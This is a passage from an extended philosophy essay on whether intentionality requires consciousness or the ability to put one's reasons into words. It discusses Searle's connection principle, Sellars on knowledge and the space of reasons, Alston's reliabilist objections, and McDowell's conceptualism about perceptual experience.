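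This objection looks decisive against a proof, but Searle described his argument as "explanatory though not demonstrative", in a remark that Ludwig quotes. Searle can say that we know what an aspectual shape is in a conscious thought, since it is the way the person thinks of the thing, and that nobody has explained what it would be in a state that could never be conscious. This is a reasonable challenge, but other philosophers have tried to meet it. Gillett, in *Searle and the "deep unconscious"* (1996), tries to do so with a theory that bases content on biological functions and doesn't mention consciousness. Ludwig thinks that Searle should have asked what makes an unconscious state one person's and not another's. He thinks this question leads to something like the connection principle, but he left the argument for that for another occasion.

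### "Finger" and "singer"

Many English speakers pronounce a hard *g* in "finger" but not in "singer". Roughly, they leave it out when the word comes from a verb ending in "-ng". If they learn that to "bling" is to look under tables, they call someone who does it a "blinger", without a hard *g*, so they can't simply have memorised a list of words. Ned Block used this rule in 1990 to argue that Searle's requirement that intentional states be accessible to consciousness "in principle" lets in the states he wanted to keep out. Block admitted that there was no strong evidence that speakers represent the rule. But Searle objected to the idea of such a representation, however good the evidence for it.

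Block's argument builds on an imaginary case that Searle himself discusses. Some people have the brain configuration that goes with wanting water in everyone else. They look for water, but they can never become conscious of wanting it. Nothing is wrong with them, and their brains are just made that way. Searle thinks these people do want water. He says the configuration can cause a conscious desire, but something in them is blocking it. He compares them to people with blindsight, who respond to things they say they can't see.

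We can imagine people who are *more* conscious than we are, whose brains apply the "singer" rule just as ours do, but who are aware of applying it. By Searle's reasoning, the state of our brains is capable of causing awareness of the rule, but something in us is blocking it. We can tell a similar story about any unconscious rule or computation, so the connection principle doesn't exclude any of them.

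Searle could point out that nobody is conscious of the rule, while many people are conscious of wanting water. But then whether his unusual water-seekers want anything would depend on whether ordinary people also exist. He would do better to withdraw his claim about the water-seekers and hold that they only behave as if they wanted water. The connection principle would then exclude something again. The drawback is that two people could share the brain configuration for wanting water and go to the same lengths to get it, although only one of them wanted it.

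Block also asked what Searle meant by "conscious". In one sense, a state is conscious when its bearer can reason with it and report it. The connection principle is hard to believe on this reading, because two states could be exactly alike in themselves and differ only in whether the mechanisms for reasoning and reporting could access them. It would be strange if only one of them represented anything. In another sense, a state is conscious when there is something it is like to be in it. But then Searle has to show that there is nothing it is like to be in the states he calls deeply unconscious. In an experiment that Lackner and Garrett published in 1973, people heard a different voice in each ear and attended to only one. They could report little about the other voice beyond features such as whether it was a man's or a woman's, yet it influenced how they understood ambiguous sentences in the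 voice they attended to. Block asked how Searle could be sure that there was nothing it was like to understand the voice they ignored.

Searle replied that by consciousness he meant the awareness that begins when people wake up, and that people are dimly conscious of much that they don't attend to, such as the feel of a shirt on the neck. He therefore has to accept the second reading, which makes the connection principle a claim about experience, not about what people can report. Inferring from it that Ruth must be able to say what she believes requires a further premise that connects experience with speech.

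### What has to stay the same

In *Is Intentionality Dependent upon Consciousness?*, Kriegel (2003) argues that the principle that intentional states must be potentially conscious is empty if possibility is understood very broadly. In the widest sense, it may be possible even for an amoeba to be conscious. He proposes that a state is potentially conscious if it is conscious in some possible situation with the same laws of psychology as the actual world.

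This gives Searle an answer to Block. If a law of human psychology prevents anyone from becoming aware of rules like the one for "singer", then that rule isn't potentially conscious, even if other imaginable people could become aware of it. But by the same standard Searle should probably also deny that his unusual water-seekers have the desire he attributes to them, since their psychology never allows them to become conscious of it. Kriegel's reading also makes the principle depend on what psychologists discover about the limits of awareness. Searle wanted to show that the idea of a deep unconscious made no sense, but on this reading the principle would show at most that certain states are not in fact open to consciousness.

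Kriegel mainly objects to Searle's claim that unconscious states have no aspectual shape of their own. Brain states stand in causal and informational relations to things outside the brain, and many philosophers hope to explain content through such relations. Searle would answer that any such relation between Ruth's brain and rabbits also holds between her brain and stages of rabbits' lives. But something must also make her *conscious* thought a thought about rabbits rather than stages of their lives. If this is a subtle natural relation between her brain and rabbits, it might also hold when the thought is unconscious. If it isn't natural, the mind is not wholly part of the natural world.

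Searle's best reply would be that this leaves out the possibility that aspectual shape belongs to consciousness, which he regards as a biological feature caused by the brain. Aspectual shape would then be natural without being a relation to rabbits. This position is consistent, but it doesn't explain how consciousness gives a thought its aspectual shape, and without an explanation we can't tell whether anything else could do the same.

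### States that fall short of belief

The "singer" rule may be represented in a speaker's head without being something the speaker *believes*. Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, had already defended a distinction of this kind. Subdoxastic states help produce beliefs but are not beliefs themselves. Stich argued that beliefs, unlike subdoxastic states, are accessible to consciousness and are inferentially integrated, which means that they combine with one another to produce further beliefs.

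Ruth can draw conclusions by combining her belief about the shop with almost any of her other beliefs. If she hears that the bus is late, she concludes that she'll miss the shop, and if a friend bets her that no shop in the street closes before seven, she takes the bet. A representation of a grammatical rule doesn't combine with beliefs in this way. A linguist may have represented some rule since infancy, and may also believe that if English has this rule then her rival's theory is false, yet she still won't conclude that the theory is false. She may even deny for years that English has the rule, while obeying it in her own lectures. She draws the conclusion about her rival only when her research convinces her that English has the rule.

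Searle and Stich can agree that the rule was not among the linguist's beliefs before she did the research. They disagree about whether anything in her represented it. For Stich, access to consciousness helps to distinguish beliefs from other states with content, so a state without it may still have content. This position is much weaker than the connection principle, and it leaves psychologists free to posit unconscious representations. It also explains why it sounds odd to say that a three-year-old *thinks* that verbs ending in "-ng" have a special rule.

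Stich's two features, conscious access and inferential integration, might not always go together. A Brains Blog post with the same title as his paper, *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, imagines someone who is disposed to judge consciously that a syntactic principle is true, and who believes that if it is true then Chomsky is mistaken, but who is not disposed to infer that Chomsky is mistaken. It seems natural to say that this person believes the principle but is reasoning badly, which suggests that conscious access is more important than integration. On the other hand, a man might have a repressed conviction that his father despises him, and it might affect what he concludes about every job and friendship. Most people would call this a belief, although he can't bring it to mind. Perhaps neither feature is necessary for belief, and a state can qualify by having enough of one or the other.

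In a 1996 commentary on Gillett's paper, Dan Lloyd described a view closer to Searle's. The contents of the mind might be open to the person who has them, while the processes that manage those contents are not. I would not have to guess what I was thinking, but I could learn only through science how I had come to think it.

### Phenomenal intentionality

Since Searle, philosophers who think that intentionality comes from consciousness have mostly begun with experience rather than the puzzle about sleepers. In "The Intentionality of Phenomenology and the Phenomenology of Intentionality" (2002), Terence Horgan and John Tienson argued that what it is like to be in a mental state is enough to fix one pervasive kind of content, which they called phenomenal intentionality. If a brain in a vat had experiences exactly like Ruth's as she stands in front of the shop, it would seem to the brain that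 there was a building with its shutters down, even if it had never had any contact with a shop. The experience would be mistaken, so it appears to have content.

This is easier to accept for perception than for thought. Hearing "visiting relatives can be boring" as a remark about making visits does seem different from hearing it as a remark about guests. Some philosophers think such differences show that thoughts have an experiential character of their own, and David Pitt's *The Quality of Thought* (2024) defends a view of this kind. Their critics attribute the differences to the images, words and feelings that accompany thoughts. If the critics are right, experience determines what Ruth sees but not most of what she believes.

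Defenders of phenomenal intentionality keep Searle's idea that conscious states have their content in their own right and unconscious ones do not, but not all of them keep his claim that unconscious states are genuinely intentional. Kriegel (2003) considers dropping it. When a fish detects a whale and flees, its brain state carries information that explains why it fled. Perhaps nothing determines whether the information concerns a whale or a whale's undetached parts, but the fish would flee in either case, so the explanation doesn't depend on this. Searle had argued that unconscious states must be genuinely intentional because they explain behaviour. If information without an aspectual shape can explain it, his argument fails, and one could hold that only conscious states are about anything.

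In *The Sources of Intentionality* (2011), Kriegel took a less severe view. He held that unconscious states have content derivatively, because of how an ideal interpreter would interpret them. If Ruth hurries home at twenty to six while worrying about something else, the best interpretation of her hurrying may include the belief that the shop closes at six. Unlike the similar view that led to a regress of interpretations, Kriegel's view requires interpretation only for unconscious states. The interpreter's conscious experiences have their content without it, so the series can stop there. The weak point is that an interpretation usually explains behaviour by finding a belief that was already there, whereas on Kriegel's view the belief gets its content from the interpretation.

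Angela Mendelovici, in *The Phenomenal Basis of Intentionality* (2018), is stricter. She identifies intentionality with a state's phenomenal character, so Ruth's belief has no intentionality while she sleeps. She allows that people have beliefs when they aren't thinking of them, but only in a derivative sense that depends on the contents they are disposed to ascribe to themselves. If someone woke Ruth and asked, she would agree that she thinks the shop closes at six. This derivative sense is closer to an articulability requirement than anything in Searle, because Ruth must be able to attribute the belief to herself. A dog presumably can't do that, so while it slept it would not believe, even in this sense, that its lead was by the door. But when it woke and saw the lead, its experience would be about the lead, whether or not it could explain anything.

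## Must one be able to justify what one represents? Sellars on the space of reasons

A dog that sees its lead seems to have an experience of the lead, although it can't say anything about it. In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), Sellars accepted that animals have sensations, but he denied that a sensation by itself makes anyone aware of a lead, or of the fact that it is hanging by the door. He held that this kind of awareness depends on language, and that people who know something must be able to justify what they say. Most of his argument is about knowledge, however, and deriving a condition on intentionality from it requires further premises.

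### Awareness and language

Sellars thought that earlier empiricists had confused having a sensation of red, which babies and animals can do without learning anything, with knowing without inference that something is red. A baby can have a sensation of a red triangle without seeing, or even seeming to see, that the thing in front of it is red and triangular. The phrase "sensation of a red triangle" resembles "thought of a celestial city", but for Sellars only the thought has intentionality.

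The confusion leads people to accept three claims that can't all be true:

- Anyone who senses something red thereby knows that it is red.
- Nobody has to learn how to have sensations.
- People do have to learn how to know that something is the case.

Sellars gives up the first. A sensation may be necessary for knowing that something is red, but it isn't itself a piece of knowledge.

He then goes further, to a view he calls psychological nominalism, on which awareness of sorts, resemblances and facts, and even of particular things, "is a linguistic affair". His argument concerns how a child learns a first language. Sellars thinks that a child learning "red" at first simply comes to respond to red things with the word. The child's sensations may help to cause the response, but he isn't yet aware that anything is red. Suppose instead that Ruth's nephew learns "red" by noticing that certain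 things resemble one another and then attaching the word to them. To notice the resemblance, he must already be aware of a fact, so this doesn't explain how he came to be aware of facts. Adults tend to imagine a child who hasn't yet learned a language as someone in a strange forest at night, who dimly makes out things he can't name. According to Sellars, this credits the child with an awareness that he gets only by learning a language.

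The argument shows that we can't explain all awareness of sorts as labelling sorts that people were already aware of, but it doesn't show that the explanation must involve language. A dog learns to tell its lead from a belt without being taught words for them. Sellars could call this a mere difference in response, but he would then need to explain what turns a response into awareness.

William Alston's *Sellars and the "Myth of the Given"* (2002) disputes the claim about particular things. Alston agrees that nobody knows *that* something is so without using concepts. He asks us to imagine thinking about the trees and squirrels in a front yard with our eyes shut, and then opening them. The trees are now present to us in a way they weren't before, and he thinks this presence doesn't consist in applying concepts. Something can look like a mango to a person who has never formed the concept of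 a mango.

This seems right about mangoes, but it may not show that there can be content without language. Alston accepts that a tree can appear to someone only if it exists, and that if the tree is the tallest thing in the street, the tallest thing in the street appears to her. In both respects, seeing the tree is more like kicking the shop's door than like having a belief about the shop. But a straight stick can look bent, and it is natural to say that the experience then misrepresents the stick.

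### Two hurdles for "This is green"

When Ruth looks at a scarf and says "This is green", she doesn't infer it from anything, but others can normally rely on what she says. Traditional empiricists thought that all knowledge of the world rests on observations like this, and that a person could know each of them without knowing anything else. Sellars calls this a form of the Myth of the Given. In the essay's section *Does Empirical Knowledge Have a Foundation?*, he asks what gives such a report its authority, meaning what makes it worth believing.

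If Ruth's report that the scarf is green gets its authority from her following the rules for using the word "green", the result is another version of the Given. Following a rule is more than behaving regularly, since thunder regularly comes after lightning without following any rule. To follow the rule, Ruth must say "green" because she takes the scarf to be green. Her words would then get their authority from an earlier, wordless awareness that the scarf is green, and this awareness would need to have authority without getting it from anything else.

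Sellars therefore tries the opposite approach, which he associates with what H. H. Price had called the "thermometer view". On this view, Ruth's report expresses knowledge if it comes from a reliable tendency to say or think "This is green" when, and only when, she is looking at something green in standard conditions. Nothing else has to be going on in her mind. Sellars thinks that any such account must get over two hurdles:

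1. The report must have authority.
2. The person who makes the report must recognise its authority.

The first is easy enough. If Ruth is reliable, anyone who hears her can infer that something green is in front of her. Her report is correct in the sense that it belongs to a general pattern of behaviour her community has good reason to encourage.

Sellars calls the second hurdle "the decisive one". Ruth herself must be able to make the inference her listeners make. So she needs the concepts of green, of saying "This is green", and of standard conditions. She must also know that such reports are reliable signs of green things in those conditions. Suppose the lights in the shop are yellowish, and Ruth says that the scarf looks green but that she would like to see it by the window. She seems to know when her reports are reliable. A machine that rings a bell whenever someone puts a green scarf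 under its sensor might make fewer mistakes than she does, but it doesn't know that the bell is a sign of anything.

For Sellars, Ruth has to know a general fact, that one thing is a reliable symptom of another. Taking the scarf to the window would not be enough if it were only a skill, since he says explicitly that his point isn't about knowing how to do something. This requirement implies that nobody can know by observation that a single thing is green without knowing a good deal else.

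### How did anyone come to know that?

This seems to make it impossible to get started:

1. Ruth knows by observation that the scarf is green only if she knows that her reports of green are reliable.
2. She knows this only if she knows of particular occasions on which such reports were correct.
3. She knows of those occasions only because she observed, at the time, that the things she was looking at were green.
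4. By step 1, she must already have known, on each of those occasions, that her reports were reliable.
5. That knowledge required still earlier observations, and so on without end.

Sellars rejects step 3. He agrees that Ruth must be able to cite past occasions as evidence, but she only has to know about them *now*. When she saw a green cup at the age of two, she said "green" out of a habit her parents had encouraged, without yet knowing that the cup was green. Once she had the necessary concepts, she could remember the cup as green and count the occasion as evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars* explains that children can acquire the separate habits one at a time through ordinary causes. Once a child has enough of them, connected in the right way, we can describe her as knowing things.

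Someone can remember a fact about an event that she didn't know at the time. Suppose a clock strikes four while Ruth is reading. She doesn't know how many times it struck until a moment later, when she recalls the sound and counts the strokes. Perhaps a child's memory of how the cup looked can work in the same way. Sensations would then have a role in Sellars's account, because they would give the child something to describe later without justifying anything at the time.

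Few adults remember much about being two, but the child's first evidence could come from the week before, and an adult has many later occasions to draw on. A more serious problem is that Ruth's evidence that the cup was green is presumably that it looked green to her. She is relying on her ability to recognise colours to show that she has that ability. Sellars accepts that beliefs support one another in this way, and says that inquiry is rational because it can call any claim into question, "though not all at once".

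In *Sellars and the Space of Reasons*, John McDowell instead rejects step 2. He denies that confidence in one's own reliability has to rest on evidence from past cases, so the regress never begins. But if Ruth can know that she is reliable without such evidence, McDowell needs to explain why this isn't a thermometer view of that knowledge.

### The step from knowledge to intentionality

Sellars's best-known remark comes in section 36, as part of his answer to the regress. He says that when we call a state one of knowing, we place it in the "logical space of reasons" rather than describe it empirically. This space involves justifying one's statements and being able to justify them.

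This remark is about *knowing*, and the two hurdles are also conditions for a report to express knowledge. A report can fail to express knowledge and still be about something. Suppose Ruth had no idea that lighting affects colours, and called a blue scarf green under the yellowish lights. Her report would be false, so it wouldn't express knowledge, but it would still be about the scarf.

McDowell argues that the remark "generalizes", noting that Sellars uses "epistemic" for more than knowledge. Sellars counts something's looking red to someone as an epistemic fact, although having something look red isn't knowing that it is red. He also equates the "epistemic character" of thinking of a celestial city with its intentionality. On McDowell's reading, we place a state in the space of reasons whenever we describe it as an exercise of conceptual capacities. McDowell compares this to Donald Davidson's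 idea that an ideal of rationality governs talk of beliefs and desires. When we explain Ruth's hurrying by her belief about the shop, we show why hurrying made sense to her, which is different from showing that her legs obeyed the laws of mechanics.

This is good evidence about what Sellars meant. But a state could belong in the space of reasons in the sense that other beliefs count for or against it, or in the sense that its bearer can say which beliefs do. The comparison with Davidson supports the first sense. Ruth's belief about the shop conflicts with the notice the owner has just put up, and it would do so even if she could never explain the conflict.

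To get the second sense we need an argument about what it takes to have concepts. We can put one together from section 19 of the essay, where Sellars says that a person has the concept of green only if she knows which conditions are suitable for telling colours by looking:

1. Ruth can think that something is green only if she has the concept of green.
2. She has this concept only if she knows in what conditions people can tell a thing's colour by looking.
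3. She knows something only if she can justify it.
4. So she can think that something is green only if she can justify some of what she thinks.

This would give us the general version of an articulability requirement. Ruth could keep her belief about the shop after forgetting who told her the closing time, provided that she could justify other things. To extend the conclusion to all intentional states, we would also need to assume that other concepts are like the concept of green and that every intentional state involves concepts. The second assumption follows if we accept psychological nominalism, and McDowell later defended something similar for perceptual experience.

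Sellars has a reason for the second premise. He rejects the thermometer view as an account of meaning, and not only as an account of knowledge. On that version of the view, "red" means red because it has the grammar of a predicate and people tend to produce it when they see red things. Sellars says that when we explain that the German word "rot" means red, we aren't reporting a relation between a word and a colour. We are saying that "rot" does the same job in German that "red" does in English. The job may be complicated, and a person may need to know a great deal to do it. (Robert Brandom later built a whole theory of content on the part of the job that consists in making inferences.)

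Still, the premise seems too strong. A child who carries a scarf to the window before saying what colour it is appears to have the concept of green, even if she has never thought about lighting in general. Sellars can reply that she doesn't yet *know* what conditions are suitable. But if this practical ability is enough for having the concept, then having it doesn't imply that she can justify anything.

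### Being justified and justifying

Alston (1983), in *What's Wrong with Immediate Knowledge?*, attacks the third premise, that people know only what they can justify. He notes that the view Sellars rejects after setting up his second hurdle is now called reliabilism. Reliabilists think that a true belief counts as knowledge, roughly, if it was formed in a way that generally produces true beliefs, whether or not the believer knows this. Alston objects that Sellars also requires the speaker to recognise the authority of her report, without arguing for this requirement.

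He suspects that this looks obvious because people confuse *being justified* in a belief, which is a condition a person is in, with *justifying* a belief, which is something she does. The phrase "a justified belief" can suggest either. Hardly anyone thinks that Ruth must actually have justified each of her beliefs, but someone who confuses the two will naturally assume that she must at least be *able* to. This assumption is no better than the idea that a tenant has a right to stay in her flat only if she can prove it. She still has that right if she has lost the lease and forgotten where the landlord keeps his copy.

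Alston often takes himself to know that his wife is upset, although he would find it hard to say how he can tell. He says the same about much of what people know of history and geography. The usual example in this debate is chicken-sexers, who are said to sort chicks by sex without knowing how they do it. Infants and dogs learn about their surroundings by perception, though they can't assess their beliefs at all. Alston grants that such assessment is valuable and that we need it to answer sceptics. But if only those who can do it have knowledge, we will need another word for what everyone else learns by perception.

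Alston found no argument in Sellars, but Laurence BonJour offered one. BonJour said that it is irresponsible to accept a belief without a good reason to think it true, and that being justified is basically being responsible. This makes sense for a juror, but it doesn't fit perception. When Alston seems to see a truck coming down the street, he can't choose whether to believe it. We also can't call a dog irresponsible for believing there is food in its bowl, yet the dog seems to know there is.

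Alston also distinguishes what someone needs in order to *have* a belief from what *justifies* it, and this matters for the argument about concepts. A person needs vocal cords to make a spoken request, but they don't justify her request. Similarly, a child probably can't believe that 2 + 3 = 5 without knowing that 1 + 1 = 2 and other bits of arithmetic, but it doesn't follow that this knowledge is what justifies her belief. Alston is therefore willing to allow that people can't have a single concept without having many and knowing various things, which is very close to the second premise. But if a child can know those things without being able to justify them, she can have the concept without being able to justify anything.

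### Replies on Sellars's behalf

In "Epistemic Principles", a lecture published in 1975, Sellars suggested that saying "I know" amounts to saying that something is true and that one has reasons good enough to support a guarantee. The reasoning he asked for is modest. In his example, Jones sees a red apple and thinks "Lo! Here is a red apple". Jones can then reason that he has just had this thought, that nothing suggests anything is wrong, and that he therefore has good reason to believe there is a red apple in front of him. This reasoning is a further thought *about* his original belief, not the way he arrived at it, and it is available to him if anyone asks.

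This is a reasonable answer to the example of Alston's wife. Alston may not know which signs he is responding to, but he can say that he has lived with her for years and is usually right about her moods. That would be the kind of reason Sellars has in mind. The answer doesn't help with infants and dogs, though, and Alston objects that defining knowledge in terms of reasons assumes what Sellars needed to prove.

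Brandom objects to the second hurdle for a different reason. He thinks that if Ruth had to appeal to her own reliability, her observation would turn into an inference. She would be reasoning that she is inclined to call the scarf green and is reliable about such things, so it must be green. McDowell answers that one piece of knowledge can support another without being a premise for it. If someone questions Ruth's report, she can say "This is a good light for telling colours" to help show that she is entitled to it. But she didn't infer the scarf's colour from the quality of the light. His answer shows that Sellars's requirement is compatible with observation, but not that observers have to meet it.

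Sellars also thought that facts about knowledge can't be analysed wholly in other terms, just as many philosophers deny that facts about what is good can be. This needn't count against reliabilism, since Alvin Goldman, a leading reliabilist, also regarded "justified" as a term of appraisal. In a passage that Alston quotes, Goldman says he is looking for conditions that specify when a belief is justified, not for a definition of the word. We can agree that calling a belief justified evaluates it and still deny that the believer must be able to make that evaluation, in the way that a dive can deserve a high score even if the diver has no idea how judges award points.

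Thermometers are more of a problem for reliabilists, since a good one is highly reliable but knows nothing. A reliabilist will say that this is because a thermometer has no beliefs. But then she needs to explain why Ruth's response to the scarf is a belief when the movement of mercury in a tube isn't. If the answer is that Ruth can give and assess reasons, reliabilism depends on something like Sellars's requirement, now as a condition on having content. I think this is the most promising way to use Sellars's argument. However, Ruth differs from a thermometer in many other ways. Her belief about the scarf combines with others, so that she may buy it as a present for a friend who likes green, or leave it because it clashes with her coat. A defender of Sellars's requirement has to show that these differences aren't enough for belief without the ability to justify.

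Michael Williams and Ernest Sosa disagree about whether the theory of knowledge can be separated from questions about mind and language. Williams defends Sellars's exclusion of merely animal knowledge, and reads him as hoping to bypass epistemology with an adequate philosophy of mind and language. Sosa replies that the epistemological issues are largely independent of both. If Sosa is right, we can't refute reliabilism by appealing to what it takes to have a thought. But it would also be hard to draw a conclusion about which creatures have thoughts from Sellars's two hurdles for knowledge.

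### What the dog can represent

McDowell generalises Sellars's remark about the space of reasons. On his version, an animal that runs from a predator is responding to something that is in fact a reason to run, but it doesn't respond to the danger *as* a reason, because it can't step back and ask whether it should be running. McDowell thinks that only language users can do this, so only they occupy the space of reasons in the strict sense. He sees no need to deny that other animals have beliefs and desires, or even knowledge of a kind, and he regards whether to say they have concepts as a choice of terminology.

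Sellars's own view softened too. In *Mental events*, Sellars (1981) distinguished two kinds of form that a representation can have. It has propositional form if it represents an object as having some character, which even a map can do. It has logical form only if it belongs to a system with separate symbols for notions such as "if", "all" and "some". James O'Shea uses an imaginary language, Jumblese, to illustrate how a representation can have propositional form without logical form. In Jumblese, writing an object's name in italics represents the object as red, and writing the name with a capital letter represents the object as triangular. An italic capital *A* therefore represents object *a* as a red triangle, without any words for "red" or "triangle".

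According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sellars now accepted that animals have representations with propositional form and can make simple inferences with them. An animal can go from "smoke here" to "fire nearby". A person can also think that wherever there is smoke there is fire, and use this generalization as a premise. So the dog may represent its lead as hanging by the door, and may expect a walk when someone takes it down. But it can't think that things which look like this are usually leads. Sellars had required that kind of thought of anyone who knows that a scarf is green.

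## Perception that could be put into words: McDowell and his critics

Sellars thought that Ruth's sensation of green helps to cause her report that the scarf is green but does not help to justify it. Ruth would probably object that her reason for thinking the scarf is green is that she can see it. In *Mind and World* (1994), McDowell tried to explain how what a person sees can be her reason for what she believes. He concluded that people's perceptual experience already involves concepts. He later argued that a person could make any aspect of that experience the content of a claim, which is the most literal of the articulability requirements.

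### How can an experience be a reason?

McDowell's argument has two main premises:

1. People's thoughts about the world have content only if experience can give them reasons for or against those thoughts.
2. Only something with conceptual content can give a person a reason for a thought.
3. People do have thoughts about the world.
4. So their experience has conceptual content.

The first premise concerns content, not knowledge. In *Reason and Nature*, McDowell (2000) insists that the question of whether anyone knows anything can't arise until there are thoughts that the world can make correct or incorrect. Such thoughts, he says, must face, in Quine's phrase, "the tribunal of experience". If nothing Ruth saw or heard could count against her beliefs about the shop, it would be hard to say why they were about a shop at all. McDowell therefore doesn't need the step from knowledge to intentionality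 that caused trouble for Sellars's argument.

According to McDowell, philosophers who reject his conclusion tend to swing between two mistakes. One is the Myth of the Given, which here means the idea that a bare sensation can justify a belief. Suppose a gust of wind blows Ruth into her neighbour's garden. Nobody can blame her for being there, but the wind hasn't given her a reason to be. Likewise, a bare sensation would excuse Ruth's belief that the scarf is green without justifying it.

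The other mistake is to say that experiences cause beliefs but only other beliefs can justify them. Davidson held this coherence theory. McDowell objects that it leaves thought "spinning in a void". Ruth's beliefs might fit together perfectly, but nothing she saw would be a reason to change them. Davidson could answer that the world still affects what she believes, and that the usual causes of her beliefs help determine what they are about. McDowell complains that Davidson gives up the idea that thought must answer to experience without explaining why it seems so compelling. That may be true, but it doesn't show that the idea is correct.

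McDowell thinks people overlook a third option because they assume that an impression on the senses, being a natural event, can't also belong in the space of reasons. He replies that learning a language gives people a second nature. When Ruth looks at the scarf, she can't choose what she sees, but seeing it already draws on the concepts she would use to judge that it is green. Her experience has the same content as this "counterpart judgement", whether or not she makes the judgement. Someone who has measured the lines in the Ponzo illusion no longer believes that the upper one is longer, but it still looks longer.

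Most of the dispute is about the second premise. Suppose that Ruth's experience accurately represents the scarf as green without using any concepts. Her belief that the scarf is green is then true. Why isn't that enough to give her a reason for it? In *Mind and World*, McDowell compares her situation to the small adjustments that a skilled cyclist makes on a bend. They are the right adjustments for staying upright, but the cyclist doesn't have a reason for each of them. McDowell holds that to believe something for a reason, Ruth must be able to say something like "because it looks green".

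This builds an articulability requirement into the premise, and Alston's distinction between being justified and justifying counts against it. Also, being able to cite an experience as a reason doesn't show that the experience has conceptual content. A doctor can cite a rash as her reason for a diagnosis, and a rash has no content at all. McDowell can reply that the doctor's reason is the *fact* that the patient has a rash, from which she infers a disease, whereas Ruth doesn't infer the scarf's colour from a fact about her own experience, because she simply sees that it is green. Perception does ordinarily seem to work this way. But someone who thinks experience is nonconceptual can also say that Ruth moves straight from seeing the scarf to believing it is green, and needs concepts only for the belief.

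### What "could" means

A glance at the scarf takes in its colour, folds and uneven fringe, and no single judgement covers them all. Charles Travis also objected that how things look is not a claim about how they are. A wax lemon and a real one look alike, and it is up to the viewer to decide what to make of that look. *McDowell and the Contents of Intuition* (Browning 2019) traces McDowell's change of mind mainly to Travis's criticisms.

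In *Avoiding the Myth of the Given* (2008), McDowell withdrew his earlier assumptions that an experience has "the sort of content judgements have" and that its content includes everything it lets a person know without inference. He illustrates the second mistake with the example of seeing a cardinal. Someone who knows birds can tell at once that it is a cardinal, but the concept of a cardinal need not be in the content of her experience. The experience presents a bird of a certain shape and colour, and her ability to recognise cardinals enables her to know that it is one.

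McDowell now says that perception gives people intuitions, in Kant's sense of having something in view. All the content of an intuition is conceptual, because the person could make each aspect of what she sees the content of a claim, even though the intuition is not already divided into claims.

The word "could" makes the requirement easier to meet in several ways. Ruth doesn't have to say or think anything about the fringe. She doesn't need a word for its pattern, or even a settled way of thinking about it, since she can introduce one by looking at the fringe and saying that it is knotted like *this*. The requirement also applies to each aspect separately, not to all of them together. In a 1960 experiment, for example, George Sperling flashed up twelve letters in three rows for a twentieth of a second. People could name only four or five. But if a tone just afterwards indicated which row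 to report, they could name about three of its four letters, whichever row it was.

The requirement is stricter about who must have the ability. The perceiver herself must have it, so it isn't enough that a scientist could describe what she sees. She must also already be able to make claims about some things, so a creature without language doesn't qualify merely because it could have learned one.

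Roskies (2004), in *Enzo and Me*, describes a novice and an expert tasting a 1982 Bordeaux. The novice finds it a fantastic, complex red, while the expert also notices strong tannins and a hint of butterscotch. Roskies takes conceptualists, who hold that all the content of experience is conceptual, to say that the two have different taste experiences because the novice lacks the expert's concepts. On McDowell's revised view, however, the butterscotch could be part of what both taste, provided the novice could learn to pick it out and talk about it.

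It is unclear whether the revised requirement is still substantial. Tim Crane has pointed out that many defenders of nonconceptual content could accept what McDowell says about putting experience into words. They would say that Ruth turns nonconceptual content into conceptual content when she describes the fringe. McDowell must insist that the content was already conceptual, because it already had a form that a claim can have. The requirement does exclude some things, such as the comparison Ruth's visual system makes between the images on her two retinas. She can read about this comparison in a textbook, but she can't become aware of it by attending more carefully to what she sees. Most of McDowell's opponents would agree, however, that the comparison isn't part of her experience.

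### More shades than words

Evans, who introduced the idea of nonconceptual content, thought that perception belongs to an "informational system" that also includes memory and testimony. *What Makes Perceptual Content Non-conceptual?* quotes him as calling this system "the substratum of our cognitive lives". On his view, people apply concepts when they make judgements based on this information, but they can have the information without having those concepts. One reason to think so is that perception is finer-grained than people's concepts. Ruth, for example, can see that two green scarves differ slightly in shade, although she would call both bottle green.

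McDowell replied that Ruth can think of each colour as "that shade". She doesn't need a name for it because she can use the scarf as a sample. Abath (2005) points out in *Nonconceptual Content, Fineness of Grain and Recognitional Capacities* that this reply relies on a capacity to recognise whatever we perceive. McDowell added that this capacity might not last long. Ruth has the concept if she can still think about the shade for a little while after looking away.

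Even this requirement may be too strong. In *Demonstrative Concepts and Experience*, Sean Kelly objected that people can often tell two shades apart side by side but can't say, moments later, which of the two they are looking at. Someone choosing paint may see that one sample is a little warmer than another, but be unable to tell which it is when she is then shown one alone. If having a concept of a shade requires being able to recognise it again, she saw more than she had concepts for.

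A conceptualist can drop the demand for memory. While Ruth is looking at the first scarf, she can think that her coat isn't that shade, that her friend's coat is, and that the scarf would therefore suit her friend better. She uses the same idea in several thoughts and draws a conclusion from them. It seems stubborn to deny that she has a concept merely because she will lose it when she leaves the shop.

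Christopher Peacocke raised the opposite worry, that demonstrative concepts are finer-grained than experience. "That shade", "that red" and "that scarlet" express different concepts, since someone could have the first without knowing what scarlet is. But a scarf can look the same to people who think of its colour in these different ways. This is a good objection to the claim that one of these concepts makes up the content of the experience, but it doesn't affect McDowell's later view, on which the three phrases are different ways of expressing one aspect of what a person sees.

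### Learning a concept by looking

There is a further problem with the reply that Ruth can think "that shade". She seems to be able to form the thought *because* she sees the shade, so it can't be the thought that explains her seeing it. Roskies develops this into an argument about learning:

1. People learn many of their concepts from perceptual experience.
2. If all the content of experience consisted of concepts the person already had, nobody could experience the features she needed to learn a new concept from without already having that concept.
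3. So either some of the content of experience is nonconceptual, or people don't learn these concepts and must be born with them.

Roskies thinks it is biologically and psychologically implausible that people are born with these concepts. A conceptualist could say that people build new concepts out of old ones, as someone who knows about parallel lines might learn what a trapezium is. But people can't learn their first concepts this way, and it doesn't seem to be how anyone learns what butterscotch tastes like.

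The conceptualist also cannot say that people form the demonstrative concept on the spot and then learn from it. To form the concept of "that shade", Ruth has to attend to the scarf's shade and not its texture, and Roskies argues that this requires nonconceptual content in Ruth's experience. Her argument is strongest for deliberate shifts of attention. A sudden flash may attract someone's attention through processes the person was never aware of, so the person need not have experienced the flash before attending to it.

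On McDowell's revised view, Ruth could see the shade without already having the concept, as long as she could go on to form one. But Roskies was attacking the claim that experience involves possessing and exercising the concepts that characterise it, and McDowell escapes her argument by giving up that claim for many aspects of experience.

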